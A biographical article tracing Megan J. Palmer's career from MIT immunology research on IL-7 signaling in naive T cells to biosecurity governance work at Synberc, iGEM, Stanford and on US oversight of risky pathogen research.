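# Megan J. Palmer: a career from biological engineering to biosecurity policy

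## Doctoral research at MIT and early interest in policy, 2004 to 2010

Megan J. Palmer is a biological engineer who has spent most of her career on biotechnology policy, which concerns how governments, companies and laboratories should handle the risks and benefits of engineering living things. The 2026 page for the Hoover Institution's *Bio Leadership Summit*, a meeting at Stanford University, lists her as Lead for Responsible Innovation at ARPA-H, the US government agency that funds high-risk health research.

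Much of her work concerns synthetic biology, the engineering of living things from designed genetic parts. Suppose a laboratory adds plant genes to baker's yeast so that the yeast makes a painkiller. Keeping the yeast from escaping down the drain is part of biosafety, the prevention of accidental harm from biological work. Biosecurity is the prevention of deliberate misuse of biological materials, knowledge and tools, which here includes keeping the yeast from drug traffickers. The project is also dual-use research, meaning well-intended work whose results could help someone cause harm, because a strain that makes the drug cheaply for a hospital would do the same for a trafficker.

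Palmer's own training lay elsewhere, in chemistry and then in the immune system.

### From chemistry to bioengineering

Palmer did not set out to be a scientist. In *Interview with Dr. Megan Palmer*, published by the student synthetic biology competition iGEM during her years at Stanford, she recalled liking English, social studies and the arts at school as much as science and mathematics. The FIRST robotics contest helped push her toward engineering. She and some classmates persuaded their physics teacher to mentor a team, built a robot that played hockey, and finished second to last.

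At Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, Palmer was most drawn to the biosciences, but most of her classmates there wanted to become doctors, and her interests extended beyond health. She switched to an engineering science degree and, because Queen's did not offer bioengineering, concentrated on chemistry and systems engineering. Her page on the laboratory wiki OpenWetWare, *User:Mpalmer*, lists a B.Sc.E. in Engineering Chemistry from 2004 and the Queen's University Medal, which she won that year. For her undergraduate thesis, she designed a bioreactor, a vessel for growing microbes, in which a chosen mixture of microbes broke down the pollutant benzene. Polymer beads in the vessel took up some of the benzene, which made the process more efficient.

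A professor who knew of her interest in biology found her a summer post in 2003 in a stem cell laboratory at the University of Calgary, in her hometown. She spent many hours there watching cells grow and turn into other cells, and told iGEM that it was "the most beautiful and inspiring thing." She then applied to graduate programs in bioengineering and chose the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she earned her doctorate in biological engineering in 2010. Palmer names Douglas Lauffenburger and Darrell Irvine as her advisors, but MIT's library catalog lists only Lauffenburger.

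### The thesis: how the body keeps its unused T cells

Palmer's doctoral thesis, *Cytokine signaling control of naïve CD8⁺ T-cell homeostasis*, completed in 2010, is about how the body maintains its supply of certain immune cells. T cells are white blood cells, and each carries a surface receptor that fits particular target molecules. CD8⁺ T cells, named after another surface protein, kill infected cells. A T cell that has not yet met its target is called naïve. Because future infections are unpredictable, the body has to keep a large and varied stock of naïve cells alive, a process biologists call homeostasis.

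Naïve T cells depend on two signals. One comes through the T cell receptor, which binds weakly to fragments of the body's own proteins as the cell moves around. The other is interleukin-7, or IL-7, a cytokine (a protein that cells release to signal to other cells). When IL-7 binds to its receptor on a T cell, it starts several chains of reactions that control whether the cell survives, takes up sugar or divides. Palmer and five co-authors reviewed what biologists knew of these reactions in *Interleukin-7 receptor signaling network* (2008). They described many factors that raise or lower the signal. For example, the IL-7 receptor shares parts with the receptors for other cytokines, feedback loops adjust the response, and neighboring cells compete for the same IL-7. It was far from obvious which factor mattered most.

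*Intrinsic heterogeneity in the survival and proliferation capacities* (Mahajan, 2009), the thesis of a fellow MIT student who had by then collaborated with Palmer for three years, describes a "competition-diversity paradox." The body's stock of naïve CD8⁺ T cells stays varied, which was hard to explain under the usual assumptions. Immunologists generally assumed that these cells all responded alike to IL-7 and differed only in how strongly their T cell receptors bound the body's own proteins. If so, the strong binders should slowly crowd out the rest.

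Palmer first planned to study how the two signals work together. OpenWetWare's *Lauffenburger:Megan Palmer*, an early project summary, proposes a culture system in which she could control both signals at once and build statistical models of the result. The medical motive was T cell recovery after chemotherapy or a viral immunodeficiency, when the remaining cells must multiply to replace the many destroyed. The finished thesis instead centers on her finding that naïve cells differ in their response to IL-7 even without any signal through the T cell receptor, which meant that the assumption behind the paradox was wrong.

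#### The experiments

The two students sorted cells by a surface protein called CD5, whose level roughly tracks how strongly a cell's T cell receptor binds the body's own proteins. In the basic test Mahajan describes, he took cells from two strains of mice, each engineered so that its T cells carry a single known receptor. OT-1 cells have high CD5 and F5 cells have low CD5. He loaded both with a dye that grows fainter each time a cell divides, then kept them in the same dish for seven days with 10 nanograms of IL-7 per milliliter (ng/mL). The OT-1 cells divided far more, but only at doses above 1 ng/mL.

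Two strains of engineered mice might differ in many ways, so Mahajan repeated the test with CD5-high and CD5-low cells from ordinary mice and got the same pattern. The cells in the dish might also have been stimulating one another, because T cells display small amounts of the molecules that T cell receptors bind. He therefore used T cells from mice that lack a gene needed for that display. The gap persisted, with 23.5% of the CD5-high cells dividing against 4.7% of the CD5-low cells. He even found a modest difference, which genes could not explain, when he split OT-1 cells by CD5 level, although they all have the same T cell receptor. He suspected that the thymus, the organ where T cells mature, has a lasting effect on each cell.

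High CD5 was no advantage when IL-7 ran short. Without it, the CD5-low cells lived longer.

To investigate why the two groups responded differently, Mahajan measured their IL-7 receptors. IL-7 makes a T cell withdraw these receptors from its surface, which hides any underlying difference in their number, so he let the cells rest overnight without it. The CD5-high cells then clearly carried more receptors. He next gave both groups IL-7 and measured the reactions inside the cells, beginning with the activation of a signaling protein called STAT5 after 20 minutes. The response was stronger in the CD5-high cells, but he did not establish whether the extra receptors were the whole cause or the signaling machinery inside the cells also differed.

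#### Receptor numbers and two thresholds

By her own account, Palmer combined experiments with mathematical modeling to study how IL-7 binds its receptor and how the signal follows, and found that the number of receptors was the "dominant controller" of a cell's response. Palmer, Mahajan and colleagues published the work in 2011 as *Signaling thresholds govern heterogeneity in IL-7-receptor-mediated responses* in *Immunology and Cell Biology*. They traced the stronger response of CD5-high cells directly to their greater number of surface receptors.

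They also explained how a small difference in receptors could have a large effect on one outcome and none on another. A cell needs a much stronger IL-7 signal to divide than to survive. In an example with invented numbers, survival requires a signal of 10 and division a signal of 90. If IL-7 is plentiful and one cell's receptors produce a signal of 80 while another's produce 100, both cells survive but only the second divides.

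The same mechanism explains the results in live mice. In animals with a normal number of T cells, the natural level of IL-7 favored neither group, and the mixture stayed stable. In animals short of T cells, or in normal animals injected with extra IL-7, the CD5-high cells multiplied more than the others. IL-7 therefore affects the variety of T cells as well as their number. This does much to resolve the paradox, because under normal conditions no group gets enough IL-7 to take over. Palmer added that cells with more receptors also use up more IL-7, and that this "overconsumption" can shorten their survival.

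Extra IL-7 favors T cells whose receptors bind the body's own proteins more strongly. Palmer inferred from the mouse results that using IL-7 to rebuild a patient's T cells might therefore increase the share of cells that are more likely to react against the patient. She raised this as a consideration in designing such therapies.

#### What later researchers did with the result

The 2011 paper drew a commentary in the same issue of the journal, under the title "Not all naive CD8 T cells are created equal." Two years later a group of British mathematicians and immunologists used its measurements in a model of how the number of naïve T cells in a person changes from birth to adulthood. Reynolds, Coles and colleagues (2013), in *Mathematical Model of Naive T Cell Division and Survival IL-7 Thresholds*, related the strength of the signal inside a cell to the IL-7 around it by a saturating curve:

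S = 600 · I / (0.025 + I)

Here I is the concentration of IL-7 in ng/mL and S is the signal in arbitrary "signaling units." The curve rises steeply at first, then flattens toward a maximum of 600. At I = 0.025, the signal is 600 × 0.025 / 0.05 = 300, half the maximum.

The curve comes from Reynolds and colleagues' own study of IL-7 receptors. They then used Palmer's data to decide how much signal a cell needs. Her experiments had shown cell survival changing markedly at about 0.003 ng/mL and OT-1 cells dividing above 1 ng/mL. The equation gives signals of about 67 and 585 for those doses, and the modelers set the average thresholds for survival and division at 60 and 600. At the half-maximum signal of 300, a typical cell stays alive but does not divide. The division threshold equals the curve's maximum, so about half of all naïve cells would never divide on IL-7 alone, however much they received.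 This agrees with Palmer's observation that F5 cells did not divide even with excess IL-7.

The idea changed when it was borrowed, though. In Palmer's account, cells have similar thresholds but different numbers of receptors. Reynolds and colleagues gave every cell the same signal and let the thresholds vary, to make the equations easier to handle. They acknowledged that nothing in the literature supported their figure for how widely the thresholds vary, and they assumed that what held for two strains of engineered mice would hold for human T cells in general. Their model shows that other scientists found the two-threshold idea useful, but it does not independently test her claim about receptors.

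*IL-7 signaling must be intermittent, not continuous, during CD8⁺ T cell homeostasis* (2013) complicates the picture. It reports that prolonged IL-7 signaling made naïve cells divide, produce an inflammatory protein and then die, and that contact through the T cell receptor protected them by interrupting the signal. Timing therefore matters as well as strength, and the two signals that Palmer had first planned to study together do depend on each other. The basic observation that CD5-high and CD5-low cells behave differently has held up better. *Divide and Conquer*, a 2022 review, treats their different sensitivity to cytokines as an accepted finding and describes later experiments in which CD5-high cells also multiplied more when they met a foreign target.

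### Policy work alongside the laboratory

Palmer became involved in public questions almost as soon as she reached MIT, when she attended a seminar on stem cells and politics organized by the Technology and Culture Forum, a campus group. The forum invited her to join its steering committee as a student representative. She served from 2004 to 2010, her whole time at MIT, and by her own count helped organize more than a dozen public seminars about science and technology in society. She told iGEM that this work "catalyzed a number of different connections," and she named it, not her research on T cells, as the start of the programs she later led.

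From 2007 she was also an executive member of the MIT Science Policy Initiative, which introduced science and engineering students to public policy. By her own account, she organized seminars, short courses, workshops and trips to Capitol Hill there. She also brought several local groups together to run science cafés for the Coalition on the Public Understanding of Science, and volunteered at the Cambridge Science Festival in 2009 and 2010. Her only publications from these years are the two on IL-7, and she had not yet written on policy.

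Palmer came to synthetic biology through the same circle. She led a series of meetings on synthetic biology and society with the bioengineer Drew Endy, and worked on public engagement with Natalie Kuldell, who founded the educational organization BioBuilder. By the end of her doctorate she was still very interested in research but equally drawn to policy, ethics and work with the public, and she has said that she was unsure what to do next. She applied for postdoctoral posts in bioengineering and looked for professors who also took part in policy debates. When her last interview took her to Stanford, Kuldell suggested that she look up Endy, who had moved there. Over coffee, he asked her to be his deputy at Synberc, a multi-university center for synthetic biology, and she recalled being "thrilled – and daunted."

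## Policy work at Synberc and the iGEM competition

Synberc, short for the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, brought together laboratories at Berkeley, Stanford, MIT, Harvard, the University of California, San Francisco, and Prairie View A&M University in Texas. According to the center's successor, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2019), a group of leading synthetic biologists won support for the ten-year project from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2006, hoping that engineered microbes could turn sugar into virtually any product. Jay Keasling, a chemical engineer at Berkeley, directed the center.

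The NSF required Synberc to study the ethical, security and social sides of its work. Its grant to the center was about $23.3 million, according to *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), a New York Times report by Jennifer Gollan reposted by the campaign site GMWatch. Funders in Britain and Europe made similar demands. *Bio-fabrication* (2011), a dissertation by Bennett, an anthropologist who worked inside Synberc, links these demands to the period after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Synthetic biologists were promising to make living things easy to engineer and to share the know-how widely, which looked dangerous as well as profitable. Bennett says the funders also had public relations in mind.

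### Human practices under Paul Rabinow

Synberc divided its research into four "thrusts," three of them technical. The Berkeley anthropologist Paul Rabinow led the fourth, human practices. *Human Practice*, an early page on the center's wiki, divides this thrust into two parts. Kenneth Oye of MIT was responsible for applied research on intellectual property and on security, environmental and health risks, and Rabinow for "fundamental" research on ethics and on what kind of things engineered organisms are.

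Rabinow wanted to change how ethicists and biologists worked together. The Human Genome Project had paid for studies of its ethical, legal and social implications, an approach known as ELSI. His group objected in its statement of goals, OpenWetWare's *Rabinow lab*, that such studies stand outside the science and "downstream" of it. If a laboratory were designing a microbe that makes fuel, an ELSI study might ask how the fuel would affect farmers once it reached the market. Rabinow's group wanted to be present during the design and ask who would own the microbe, which hazards the team was ignoring and what sort of career the project rewarded. Rabinow and Bennett insisted in *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice* that collaboration meant more than observation and advice.

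In March 2010 the NSF reported that some of the center's work on security and risk seemed "primarily observational" when it should have been producing practical measures, and it called for new leadership. About six months later Drew Endy replaced Rabinow, who stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011. Three of Rabinow's doctoral students also left.

The two sides gave Gollan very different accounts. Rabinow said that he had proposed practical security and preparedness measures in memorandums, papers and conversations with Keasling, and that the center had largely ignored them. He feared that someone could order harmless-looking DNA sequences from commercial suppliers and build a deadly virus from them. Keasling called the idea of a terrorist doing this "kind of far-fetched" and said that Rabinow had failed to do his job. Kevin Costa, the center's administrative director, complained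 that Rabinow had never produced a handbook that scientists or companies could use. But Costa also said that the biologists had looked to Rabinow to lead while he waited for them to show more enthusiasm.

Costa's account of a standoff fits the other evidence best. Bennett, who was on Rabinow's side throughout, conceded that the program had met nobody's expectations, including the group's own. He blamed the biologists' greater power and status, and the habits of both biologists and social scientists. He still considered the experiment a success because it had revealed those obstacles, though the NSF had funded it for other purposes. In Rabinow's defense, the center's wiki had assigned the applied work on security to Oye, so the missing handbook was not clearly Rabinow's responsibility.

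Rabinow and Bennett published their version in 2012 as *Designing Human Practices*. In *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, a sympathetic review written for an advocacy group, Sharp (2012) called Rabinow's removal "mysterious and largely unexplained," although Gollan had reported the NSF's criticism the year before. The sociologists Balmer and Bulpin admired the book's ideas but found it difficult to read. They reported that some synthetic biologists thought it deliberately obscure and others "an undignified airing of dirty laundry." They wrote that Rabinow's name had become shorthand for scientists' worries about working with social scientists at all.

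### Palmer's post and the Practices program

Palmer began as a postdoctoral scholar in Endy's laboratory at Stanford and held the title of Deputy Director of Practices at Synberc. She then moved to a research post at Berkeley, in the California Institute for Quantitative Biosciences, and remained a visiting scholar at Stanford. A conference biography from ASU College of Law lists her at both universities in 2013.

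Her later biographies list five years as deputy director but give no dates. She finished her doctorate in 2010, the year Endy took over. She still held the Synberc title in early 2015, alongside a new security fellowship at Stanford, but in October 2016 she described the job in the past tense in *American Chemical Society AMA* (Palmer, 2016). She therefore probably held the post from late 2010 or 2011 until 2015 or 2016, around the time Synberc's ten-year project was due to end.

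The renamed program, Practices, put the responsibility on the engineers. In a 2013 conference abstract, *Synthetic Biology Practices at SynBERC*, Palmer and Endy said that researchers and their partners in industry and government should "identify and assume their roles and shared responsibilities." The program asked researchers which wider questions about their work interested or troubled them, then offered training in safety, security and intellectual property alongside their technical training. Palmer and Endy also said that they would examine where these programs failed. In an October 2013 talk at the National Academies, *Enabling Next Generation Synthetic Biology Leadership*, Palmer described the strategy as "Scale by Enabling." Specialists too few to follow every project in a growing field can still train the people who run the projects.

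This was easier for biologists to accept than an anthropologist at the bench. It also came close to what Bennett had warned against. He thought technologists wanted to reduce serious ethical thinking to "communication, community building and public education," and much of Practices' work was community building. From 2011, for example, Palmer helped organize the Synthetic Biology Slam, a series of workshops in which people from across the field presented their visions for it and contributed to a shared roadmap.

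Synberc worked with the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, to evaluate how growing engineered cyanobacteria on an industrial scale might affect the environment. Palmer also directed projects on property rights, a subject Synberc had taken up under Oye. The challenge was to reward inventors without restricting access to the basic genetic parts that everyone else needs.

### LEAP, a fellowship for young leaders

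Palmer's largest project of these years was the Synthetic Biology Leadership Excellence Accelerator Program (LEAP), which she founded and ran as executive director. LEAP aimed to prepare people early in their careers to steer biotechnology in the public interest. Palmer argued that they had little chance to learn this on the job. Christina Agapakis, one of the first fellows, told her that a postdoc rarely had time to think about the social and political side of the work.

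More than 150 people applied for the 2012 pilot, and Palmer and Endy accepted 20. The fellows came from universities, companies, government, national laboratories, think tanks and community laboratories, where amateurs can do biology. From October 1 to 5 they met at Airlie House, a conference center in Virginia, with professional facilitators and mentors who included an FBI agent and an official from the Environmental Protection Agency. Each fellow arrived with a problem and developed it into a "strategic action plan." Many worked together, and Synthetic Biology LEAP's *2012 Annual Report* (2012) contains 13 plans.

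Nathan Hillson's plan addressed the environmental risks of engineered microbes. Funders usually set aside 5% or less of a larger project's money for such research, which was too little to build anything lasting. He proposed a single block of funding for both shared testing facilities and the investigators who would use them. Ryan Morhard, a lawyer, wanted to run a mock biosecurity emergency with scientists and officials and turn it into an online exercise.

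Michal Galdzicki, Sarah Munro and Patrick Boyle proposed a consortium to set standards for synthetic biology, so that laboratories could measure and compare their products consistently. Munro worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. By 2015 NIST was setting up a Synthetic Biology Standards Consortium with academic and industrial partners, and Matthew Munson, one of the two people leading the effort, had also become a LEAP fellow. The shared name and agency make it likely that the plan contributed, but Synthetic Biology LEAP's *Synthetic Biology Leadership Excellence Accelerator Program 2015* (2015) does not explicitly connect the two.

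Palmer drew practical lessons from the pilot. The obstacles that stopped fellows from acting were often small, and one fellow offered to sleep on someone's couch to save money. Goals worked better when the organizers suggested rather than imposed them. Attention faded without continuing support, so LEAP became a yearlong program. In 2015 it had 23 fellows, who were to meet in Washington in February and at the Asilomar conference grounds in California in June. According to Synthetic Biology LEAP's *LEAP in Review*, fellows nominated themselves and competed for places. The best plans won small "catalyst grants."

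It is hard to say how much LEAP achieved. The organizers credited it with new courses, workshops and research grants, and fellows called it transformational. But the program's booklets do not compare the fellows' later work with that of the more than 130 people who applied in 2012 and did not get in. People who win a competitive place may well have become leaders without the program. Sam Weiss Evans, who helped run it, wrote that a year with "a busload of Fellows" was never going to change policy, academic incentives or the structure of the industry. He hoped that the fellows would keep questioning their own plans in their later work.

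### Human practices and safety at iGEM

LEAP reached a few dozen people at a time, while the International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition reached thousands. Endy was one of the founders of iGEM, which grew out of a 2003 course at MIT in which students designed DNA to make cells blink. Teams, mostly of undergraduates, choose a project in the spring, build it over the summer and present it in the autumn at a gathering called the Jamboree. In 2019 more than 6,000 students took part, in 353 teams from 48 countries.

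Palmer judged iGEM teams' human practices work in 2010 and 2011. By October 2016 she was leading the competition's programs in safety and responsible innovation. Bio Summit's *Megan Palmer*, an undated biography from her years as a senior research scholar at Stanford, gives her title as Director of Human Practices. Stanford University's *Megan J. Palmer*, which cites the 2019 figures, says she had led iGEM programs for ten years. That count seems to include her time as a judge.

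The name "human practices" came from Rabinow's program. In *Left to their own devices*, Balmer and Bulpin (2013) trace its arrival at iGEM to 2007, when Kristin Fuller, a social science student, joined Berkeley's team and kept notes on daily life in the laboratory. In 2008 iGEM introduced a prize for the best human practices work, and such work also came to matter for winning a gold medal. Millett (2022) describes the task as working out how a project affects the world and how the world affects the project. The University of Sheffield's 2010 team, for instance, set out to engineer bacteria that detect cholera in water. A team with such a project might ask a water company whether it would use the sensor, learn that nobody wants live engineered bacteria near a reservoir, and redesign the sensor to work in a sealed container.

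Safety screening is a separate process. Teams describe their organisms, genetic parts and procedures on safety forms, and iGEM (2017) also requires each project to be in good standing with its university's biosafety authorities. A committee of specialists from industry, academia and government reviews the forms and checks the genetic parts that teams share through a common registry. The committee looks for dual-use risks as well as laboratory hazards, and considers how people might use a project later. National and university rules still apply, but Gillum, a committee member, points out that no international rules exist for synthetic biology. iGEM therefore has to write its own rules and make them fair to teams from every country.

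#### Can a competition teach responsibility?

Balmer and Bulpin doubted that it could, at least as iGEM then ran it. They spent ten months with the Sheffield team and drew on 27 interviews, some of which the students conducted with members of other teams. When asked about ethics, nearly all the participants from other teams said they had met no ethical problems and expected none. Balmer and Bulpin concluded that most human practices projects were superficial additions to the engineering. Students tended to work on packaging and promoting their invention, and gave little thought to how they were making it or whom they were leaving out. In effect, iGEM had kept Rabinow's term but returned to the ELSI approach he had rejected.

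Those interviews date from 2010, when Palmer was a new judge, so they are limited evidence about the program she later led. A case from 2016 is more informative. One team worked on a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population because more offspring inherit it than normally would, so a mistake could spread far beyond the laboratory. *iGEM and Gene Drives*, which Palmer co-wrote, reports that the safety committee spent considerable time with the students and drafted a policy for future gene drive projects during that October's Jamboree. Leading gene drive researchers reviewed the policy, and iGEM released it in February 2017. The committee could move quickly because its members had already worked on gene drives elsewhere, including at Synberc.

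Palmer and her co-authors describe the students as eloquent about the wider implications of their project, and say that iGEM had come to expect this of its teams. This partly answers Balmer and Bulpin, though the account comes from people who helped run the program and covers only one team. The students also admitted that they had not expected so much scrutiny. *The Need for Biosecurity Education in Biotechnology Curricula* (2023) makes a broader criticism, noting that iGEM is open only to students whose institutions have a team and that even participants showed gaps in their understanding of dual-use research.

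## Biosecurity research and program leadership at Stanford

Palmer had spent years teaching young engineers about safety and misuse through Synberc and iGEM. At Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), she turned to how much control governments could keep over biotechnology as it became easier to use. CISAC's *Perry Fellows take on the policy of bioengineering* announced her as an incoming William J. Perry Fellow who would spend a year studying why some countries favor central control of biological materials and information while others spread it more widely. The other two incoming fellows were a retired general who had been ambassador to Afghanistan and a nuclear policy official from the Pentagon.

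The announcement has no date, but Palmer held the fellowship by early 2015. She then became a senior research scholar at CISAC. Bio Summit lists her in that post in June 2018, and she still gave CISAC as her address in an April 2020 paper. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy began funding her biosecurity work in October 2016. Good Ventures, its partner foundation, records a renewal of $1,625,000 over three years, partly for a study of what motivates iGEM participants to take safety seriously.

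### Who judges the risk, and which risks count

Palmer wrote *A More Systematic Approach to Biological Risk* (2015) with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the microbiologist David Relman. The *Science* paper reassessed the legacy of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. Scientists often cite Asilomar as proof that they can regulate themselves. Palmer considered self-regulation essential, but told Stanford News, in *U.S. needs a new approach for governance of risky research*, that without checks it could produce a "culture of invincibility over time." She objected that a narrow set of technical experts was assessing risks on everyone's behalf.

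Palmer and her two coauthors also found that US oversight lacked central leadership, few means of enforcement existed, and there was no well-developed way to measure whether safety and security rules worked. She repeated the last criticism in most of her later papers.

Officials also need some idea of which disasters to prepare for. In 2017 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed a definition of "global catastrophic biological risks," which ContagionLive's *A Global Catastrophic Biologic Risk by Any Other Name* quotes in full. The definition covers events in which a biological agent, whether natural, deliberately released or escaped from a laboratory, could cause "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and companies together could not control. In *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2017), Palmer, Tiu and colleagues examined the Johns Hopkins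 criteria and pointed out what a strict reading would exclude, but did not offer their own definition.

The word "sudden" troubled them most. An attacker could release different agents in different places over many months, or combine an outbreak with a cyberattack, and the total harm might qualify as a catastrophe even if no single event did. Slow genetic damage to a population would not be sudden either. They agreed with Johns Hopkins that the number of deaths should not be the only measure of harm, and argued that a disease that disables people for years could do more damage than one that kills them, because the sick cannot work and need expensive care.

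Planners who take the definition literally could overlook such cases. They could also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss such as the 2009 H1N1 influenza outbreak, which falls outside the definition by ContagionLive's reading. Palmer and her co-authors treated that outbreak as a warning, because poor vaccine delivery and other weaknesses had kept health systems from containing it, and a deadlier virus would expose the same weaknesses. But a category that includes slow, nonlethal and combined events does little to help a health ministry decide what to do first. Palmer and her co-authors hoped that identifying what drives a risk, such as how easily an agent spreads, would guide priorities even without exact thresholds, but they did not rank the drivers.

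### Treating rules as experiments

In *Learning to deal with dual use*, a *Science* editorial published in March 2020 as the coronavirus spread, Palmer (2020) returned to the problem of measurement. The US government had just asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), its expert panel on dual-use research, to assess whether the rules on such research were effective. The board had not met for two years. Palmer argued that it would first have to address a neglected need for evidence. She called for systems for collecting data, places to test new policies, and a fresh look at what counts as success.

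A month later, *Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance* (Evans, Beal et al., 2020) described how such tests might work. Palmer was one of its 18 authors. The lead author, Sam Weiss Evans, had helped her run LEAP and had organized the workshop in Cambridge, England, that preceded the paper. The paper proposed that anyone who writes a biosecurity rule should state the assumptions behind it, treat the rule as a hypothesis and decide in advance how to tell whether it is working.

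The FBI, for example, had built friendly relations with universities and amateur laboratories because it assumed cooperation would work better than orders from above. It surveyed scientists' views of law enforcement but, according to Evans and colleagues, could have measured its results better if it had chosen its measures at the start.

iGEM came closer to the ideal. It had screened teams' DNA sequences for matches with known pathogens, and its own reviews showed that this raised false alarms and missed other kinds of worrying work. A harmless gene from a dangerous bacterium might set off an alarm, while a gene for a toxin from an unlisted organism might pass. iGEM therefore began to screen for what a sequence does.

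Rules against deliberate attack are much harder to test because nobody can count the attacks they prevented, although iGEM can count its false alarms. The authors accepted that a security rule must not fail catastrophically, and compared their method to an engineer's cycle of designing, building and testing. Still, their best example comes from a student competition, where mistakes usually do less harm than in a laboratory that handles deadly viruses, and Evans and Palmer both sat on the committee that oversaw the competition's safety.

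### Bio.Polis and the casebook

By the autumn of 2020 Palmer was executive director of Bio Policy & Leadership Initiatives at Stanford (Bio.Polis), which she had founded. Her title appears in Stanford Bioengineering's *Introducing the Bio Futures Fellows Program* (2020). The program was based in the Department of Bioengineering, where she was also an adjunct professor, and worked in partnership with CISAC. Endy and Relman sat on its faculty steering committee.

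Bio.Polis' *What do we do?* lists courses as well as research. In one course at Stanford's design school, students applied design methods to policy problems such as "managing safety and security during the biotechnology boom." The journalist Michael Specter taught a class on explaining disputed science to the public. Bio.Polis also contributed the sections on principles and practices to *How to Grow (Almost) Anything*, a bioengineering course open to beginners.

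The Bio Futures Fellowship offered graduate students and postdocs $3,000 each to design courses, workshops and other projects on biotechnology and ethics, with money from Stanford's Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub. Palmer mentored the fellows and also led the program's research group. Among other questions, the group studied how a technology's design makes some rules easier to apply than others. For instance, a microbe that dies without a nutrient found only in the laboratory is easier to regulate than one that thrives outdoors.

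Its most substantial study was about biorisk management, which covers both biosafety and biosecurity. *The Biorisk Management Casebook* (Greene, Brink and colleagues, 2023) was meant to show what organizations do when a project looks risky. Palmer and Evans led the work, with funding from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization. The team identified 380 organizations, narrowed the list to 52 that showed some evidence of managing biorisks, and contacted 33. Of the 22 that replied, nine completed a case study. The casebook includes eight of these, including those on the journal *Science*, the Danish and Dutch biosecurity offices, Colorado State University's biosafety office and iGEM. The team also interviewed people at 12 other organizations.

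Greene and colleagues reported six main problems:

- Organizations were unsure who should handle a risk. A funder might leave it to the university, and the university to the journal.
- Many relied on lists of dangerous agents or experiments, which can miss a new kind of hazard.
- Some could not find the experts they needed.
- Even those with established practices rarely wrote them down.
- Few had much experience with new or unusual risks.
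- Most wanted to learn from others but were reluctant to share their own practices, especially in public.

The authors suggested a standard format for reporting how a project manages its risks, private networks where organizations could share their experiences, and more training and services to supply expertise.

The selection favored organizations that already took the problem seriously. Contributors to three of the eight cases had also written the 2020 paper with Palmer and Evans, and a fourth case was iGEM. The casebook is therefore good evidence of what willing organizations do, but it cannot show how common their practices are or whether they prevent accidents. It left identifying best practices to later projects. *Motivating Proactive Biorisk Management*, a separate paper by Greene, Palmer and Relman, observed that most training teaches scientists how to manage risks and largely ignores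 whether they want to.

Bio.Polis has since closed. Its website calls it "an experiment" that is "no longer running research or programs," without giving a date or a reason. Neither Stanford nor Palmer appears to have explained the closure in public. Her departure is a plausible cause. She was still executive director in September 2022, but CISAC's announcement *The Biorisk Management Casebook*, published a month after the casebook's launch in early 2023, calls her the "former Executive Director" and gives her new job at Ginkgo Bioworks. She remained an adjunct professor. Two of the casebook's three lead authors had also taken jobs elsewhere. CISAC kept a fellowship on biotechnology and international security, whose scholars still work on some of the same questions.

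### Oversight of risky pathogen research

Shortly before she left, Palmer co-wrote a paper with much more specific demands. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) called for changes to two US policies. The 2012 policy covered "dual-use research of concern," the dual-use work that could pose a substantial threat. The 2017 policy covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens," which researchers have made more transmissible or harmful and which might cause a pandemic. Palmer was the second of six authors, three of them from the Johns Hopkins center. All six had received support from Open Philanthropy.

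| | US rules in 2022 | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic pathogens | Only those that spread easily and are also highly virulent | Any pathogen that an experiment might enable to spread efficiently between people |
| Dual-use agents | 15 listed agents | All human pathogens, plus animal and plant pathogens |
| Funding | Federal money only; for pandemic pathogens, only the health department's | All federal agencies and all private funders |
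| Reviewers of pandemic pathogen work | Unnamed government experts | Named experts from inside and outside government |
| Timing of that review | Before funding | Also when scientists change their plans later |

COVID-19 was the main argument for the first change. It killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected, while the Sudan strain of Ebola has killed more than half of known patients, but COVID-19 caused a global disaster because it spread so easily. Even a moderately transmissible virus can cause a pandemic. In each of the last four influenza pandemics, an infected person passed the virus to fewer than two others on average. Scientists cannot reliably predict how much an experiment will increase transmissibility, so the authors wanted a careful review whenever efficient spread between people could reasonably be expected.

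They also wanted reviewers to examine claimed benefits more closely. A laboratory that said its work would help vaccine development should have to provide evidence, and reviewers should ask whether a safer experiment could yield comparable information. The government should then publish the assessments, including any dissenting opinions. Without making it a formal recommendation, they also raised a moral argument that no country should do research likely to increase the risk of a pandemic without the approval of other countries, especially those least able to cope with one.

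Broad oversight can slow useful research. A laboratory testing an antiviral drug, for example, may grow a virus with the drug to see whether resistance develops. This can produce a virus that is harder to treat, but doctors need to know whether the virus can become resistant. Pannu and colleagues thought worries about hampering US defenses against outbreaks and attacks probably explained why the existing rules were so narrow. In January 2023, the NSABB voted for stricter rules of its own. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that one member, the virologist Mark Denison, voted in favor despite fearing that the changes might constrain useful work on treatments.

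Pannu and colleagues had answered that a wider scope would mean more reviews, not a ban, and that scientists could make major advances against pathogens without raising the chance of a pandemic. Examples of approved experiments would guide later applicants, much as past cases guide lawyers. Their answer addresses the fear of a ban better than the fear of delay. Extending the dual-use rules from 15 agents to every human, animal and plant pathogen would affect many more laboratories, and even an approved project has to wait for its review. Pannu and colleagues conceded that the larger program would need more resources. They noted that the government had not published the cost or staffing of the existing program, which left nobody able to estimate the delay.

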